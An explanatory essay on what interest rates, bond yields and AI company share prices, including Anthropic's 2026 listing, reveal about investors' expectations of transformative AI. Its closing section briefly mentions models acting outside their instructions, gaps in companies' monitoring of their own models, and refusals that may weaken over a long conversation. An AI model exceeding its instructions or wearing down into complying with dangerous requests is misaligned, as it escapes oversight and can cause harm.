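Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. A real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation. In a simplified form of their equation,

r = ρ + θg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and m is the chance that everyone dies in a given year. θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years see little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so lenders can charge a higher rate.

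With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If they instead expect growth to stay at 2% but see a 5% chance of extinction each year, it rises to 8%. Because both expectations raise the rate, a high rate could be evidence that people expect superintelligence to have a very large effect, but it wouldn't show whether they expect that effect to be good or bad.

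Interest rates also give pessimists a way to profit while they are alive. If the real yield on a bond that pays $100 in 30 years rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls from about $55 to $31. A trader who had bet against the bond would profit from that fall as soon as other people came to share her fears, but she would gain nothing if the catastrophe came first.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real rates with growth forecasts across dozens of countries and found that higher expected growth tends to go with higher long-term rates. Their evidence on how fear of death affects saving is thinner and relies partly on older research, such as studies of people who feared nuclear war. When they first published the argument in January 2023, the US government was paying a real rate of only about 1.5% on 30-year loans. They concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI, good or bad,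 within those 30 years.

The conclusion is more convincing about explosive growth than about extinction. With θ at 1 and no impatience, a rate of 1.5% is consistent with 1% growth and a 0.5% chance of extinction each year. Over 30 years, that risk adds up to 14%, which most people would consider high. But the low rate did show that lenders did not commonly believe that the economy would soon grow by 10% a year or that everyone would probably be dead in a decade.

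The gains from growth might also go mostly to a few owners of AI companies, whereas the equation assumes that a typical person's consumption grows. If most savers expected AI to make them poorer, they would save more, and rates could fall even as total output grew quickly. Rates also depend on other things, such as government borrowing. The 30-year real rate had risen to roughly 2.5% by 2025, but heavier borrowing alone could explain that.

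The stock market as a whole might barely move even if investors came to expect explosive economic growth. Growth raises future profits, but by the same equation it also raises the interest rate, which makes those profits worth less today. If a company's profits grow at the same rate g as the economy, and it pays them all out, its shares are worth D / (r − g), where D is next year's payment. When θ is 1, r − g equals ρ + m, so growth cancels out.

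### What happened to bonds when new models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for changes in investors' beliefs by measuring how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if each release had made explosive growth or extinction seem more likely. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds, and the effect was concentrated in bonds with many years to run.

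In Andrews and Farboodi's model, lower yields mean that investors expected less consumption growth, thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an age of plenty were less likely, or both. Greater uncertainty about growth didn't seem to explain the result. One reading is that investors had feared or hoped for more than each new AI model delivered, which could happen even if it was the most capable yet.

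The study covers only a small number of releases, and yields move for many other reasons. A long-term yield that typically changes by 0.06 percentage points a day will drift about 0.23 points over 15 trading days by chance alone. Averaging a dozen such periods still leaves a typical drift of about 0.07 points. (These figures are illustrative, not the study's.) Andrews and Farboodi report that the movements were statistically significant. But an inflation report or a central bank announcement can easily fall in the same weeks, and it would take many more releases to be confident that the pattern is real.

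Their results are also better evidence about investors than about AI. Bond traders specialize in inflation and government debt, and there is no particular reason to think they had noticed anything AI researchers had missed about the models.

### Buying shares out of fear

Investors may pay high prices for AI shares because they are optimistic about AI, or because they want a hedge, meaning an investment that pays out when other things go badly. In *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), the economist Andrew Chen suggested that people might buy the shares in case AI devastates most people's incomes while enriching the companies that own it.

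Suppose an office worker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve her income. If that happened, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her as it is today, on a common assumption about how people value money. Now compare two shares that each have a 10% chance of paying $100. The first pays if AI halves her income, and the second pays in some other situation where her income is unchanged. Both pay $10 on average, but she would be willing to pay four times as much for the first. If enough buyers are like her, AI shares will trade above the value of their expected profits.

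The hedge works only if she survives, the company stays in the lead and its owners keep the profits. She would also need a large holding. If she earns $100,000 a year and holds $5,000 of shares that rise tenfold, she gains $45,000, which is less than one year of lost pay. When Chen wrote, the public couldn't buy shares in the leading specialist AI developers, which were still private.

Putting these arguments together gives a rough guide to what theory predicts.

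| If investors come to expect | AI company's shares | Long-term real interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth, and the company keeps its profits | Probably up | Up |
| Faster growth, but rivals or governments take the profits | Down | Up |
| Big profits for AI companies and lower incomes for most people | Up, partly as a hedge | Possibly down |
| A greater chance of extinction | Down | Up |

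The second and fourth rows are identical, so even someone who watched both markets closely could not tell a world where everyone shares the gains from one where everyone dies.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Anthropic's listing gave the public its first price for a company devoted to frontier AI. The company had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, report that investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. (Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.)

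| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| November 18, offering price | $83.00 |
| November 19, opening trade | $111.50 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 |
| November 20, close | $88.65 |
| November 25, lowest trade | $73.85 |
| December 3, highest trade | $122.18 |
| December 3, close | $121.04 |

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion at its opening price, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a value of $1.63 trillion on December 3, although the share price was higher by then. The first figure counts about 18 billion shares, including those that employees and others may receive later, while the second counts only the roughly 13.3 billion that already exist. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion by the first method and about $1.1 trillion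 by the second. Anyone who compares the headline values without checking the share counts could mistake the difference for a crash.

Between November 25 and December 3, the price rose by 65%, adding about $645 billion to the value of the existing shares. Under the four invented outcomes, a rise this large would require investors to shift about 13 percentage points of probability from ordinary growth to great success in eight days. It is hard to think of anything they could have learned about superintelligence that week to justify such a shift.

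Ordinary market conditions better explain much of the movement. US share indexes hit a seven-month low on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Investors were worried about the cost of AI data centres, and Jensen Huang had suddenly resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. Anthropic's shares fell almost 9% the next day on similar concerns, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut*. The following week's recovery is less well explained. During that recovery, analysts at the investment bank Baird set a price target of $125 and wrote that Anthropic embodies both "the boldest dreams and deepest fears", according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

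Buyers at $83 didn't need to believe in superintelligence either. They could have bought the shares expecting only that Claude would remain a popular programming tool. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Even the larger valuation was about 18.5 times that figure, which is expensive but within the range investors have paid for software companies growing much more slowly.

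Some of the money came from buyers who had reasons to invest other than Anthropic's prospects. Anthropic (2026) announced at the close of the public offering that it came to 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. The offering raised $93.5 billion, and a private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and AMD. Nvidia alone planned to invest $10 billion. These companies sell Anthropic chips or computing, so some of what they paid will come back to them as revenue. Funds that track an index such as the Nasdaq 100 must also buy a company's shares once it joins the index, regardless of its prospects.

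Pessimists had less influence in those first weeks. To bet against a company, a trader usually has to borrow its shares, which can be difficult and expensive soon after a listing, and this public offering covered only about 8% of the existing shares. Early prices may therefore reflect enthusiasts' views more than later prices will.

### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is closer to a pure bet on superintelligence. It planned from the start to make safe superintelligence its first product, so it had no earlier product, such as Claude, to support its value in the meantime. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, at a reported value of $5 billion. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a reported value of $32 billion.

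If the company would be worth $6 trillion after succeeding and nothing otherwise, a price of $32 billion implies about a 0.5% chance of success. If it would be worth $600 billion after succeeding, the same price implies about a 5% chance. Investors have no good way to choose between these figures because they face Knightian uncertainty, which insurers also struggle with. The company might also be worth something without superintelligence, because a larger rival could buy it for its researchers.

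A handful of investors set a private price like this one, and people who think it is far too high have no shares to sell, so they can't push it down. Start-up investors also often have the right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything, which makes them willing to accept a higher headline value. The sixfold rise in seven months is good evidence that wealthy people wanted to back Sutskever, but nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was any closer to its goal.

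### What can an investor usefully ask?

Investors learn more from a question if outsiders can check the answer and a worried company would answer it differently from a careless one. Asking a chief executive for the probability of extinction won't help much. Amodei has answered that question, but no one can test his answer, and it doesn't help an investor choose between his company and a rival.

Investors could start by asking how often models have acted outside their instructions, how long each incident lasted before someone noticed, and what share of the company's use of its own models it monitors. Anthropic has admitted that its monitoring is incomplete, but that could mean it covers 95% of this use or 20%. If a company published that percentage every quarter, shareholders could see whether supervision was keeping up with the work that models do on their own.

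Investors should also find out who did the testing. Most of it still happens inside the AI companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The article also describes a November paper in which Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in a long conversation. So if a company claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, investors should ask what the model does on the twentieth attempt in the same conversation.

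Outside reviews vary widely in what the reviewers could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses part of Anthropic's own account of its risks. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. An investor can ask what those terms are, especially whether the company can still block a review.

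Investors can also ask how long the company could hold back its next model before running into financial trouble. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and Mills reports a warning that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. A company that would default after a three-month delay will be under more pressure to explain away a bad test result than one that could survive a year's delay.

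Large funds have a further reason to ask about safety, because an accident could also damage their other investments. Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion, including $100 million in one AI company. By skipping some safety work, the company could raise its own value by 20%, which is worth $20 million to the fund. But if this added a 1% chance of an accident that cut the fund's other investments by 30%, the expected loss would be almost $30 million. The fund would be better off if the company did the work, even though the company's share price would be lower.
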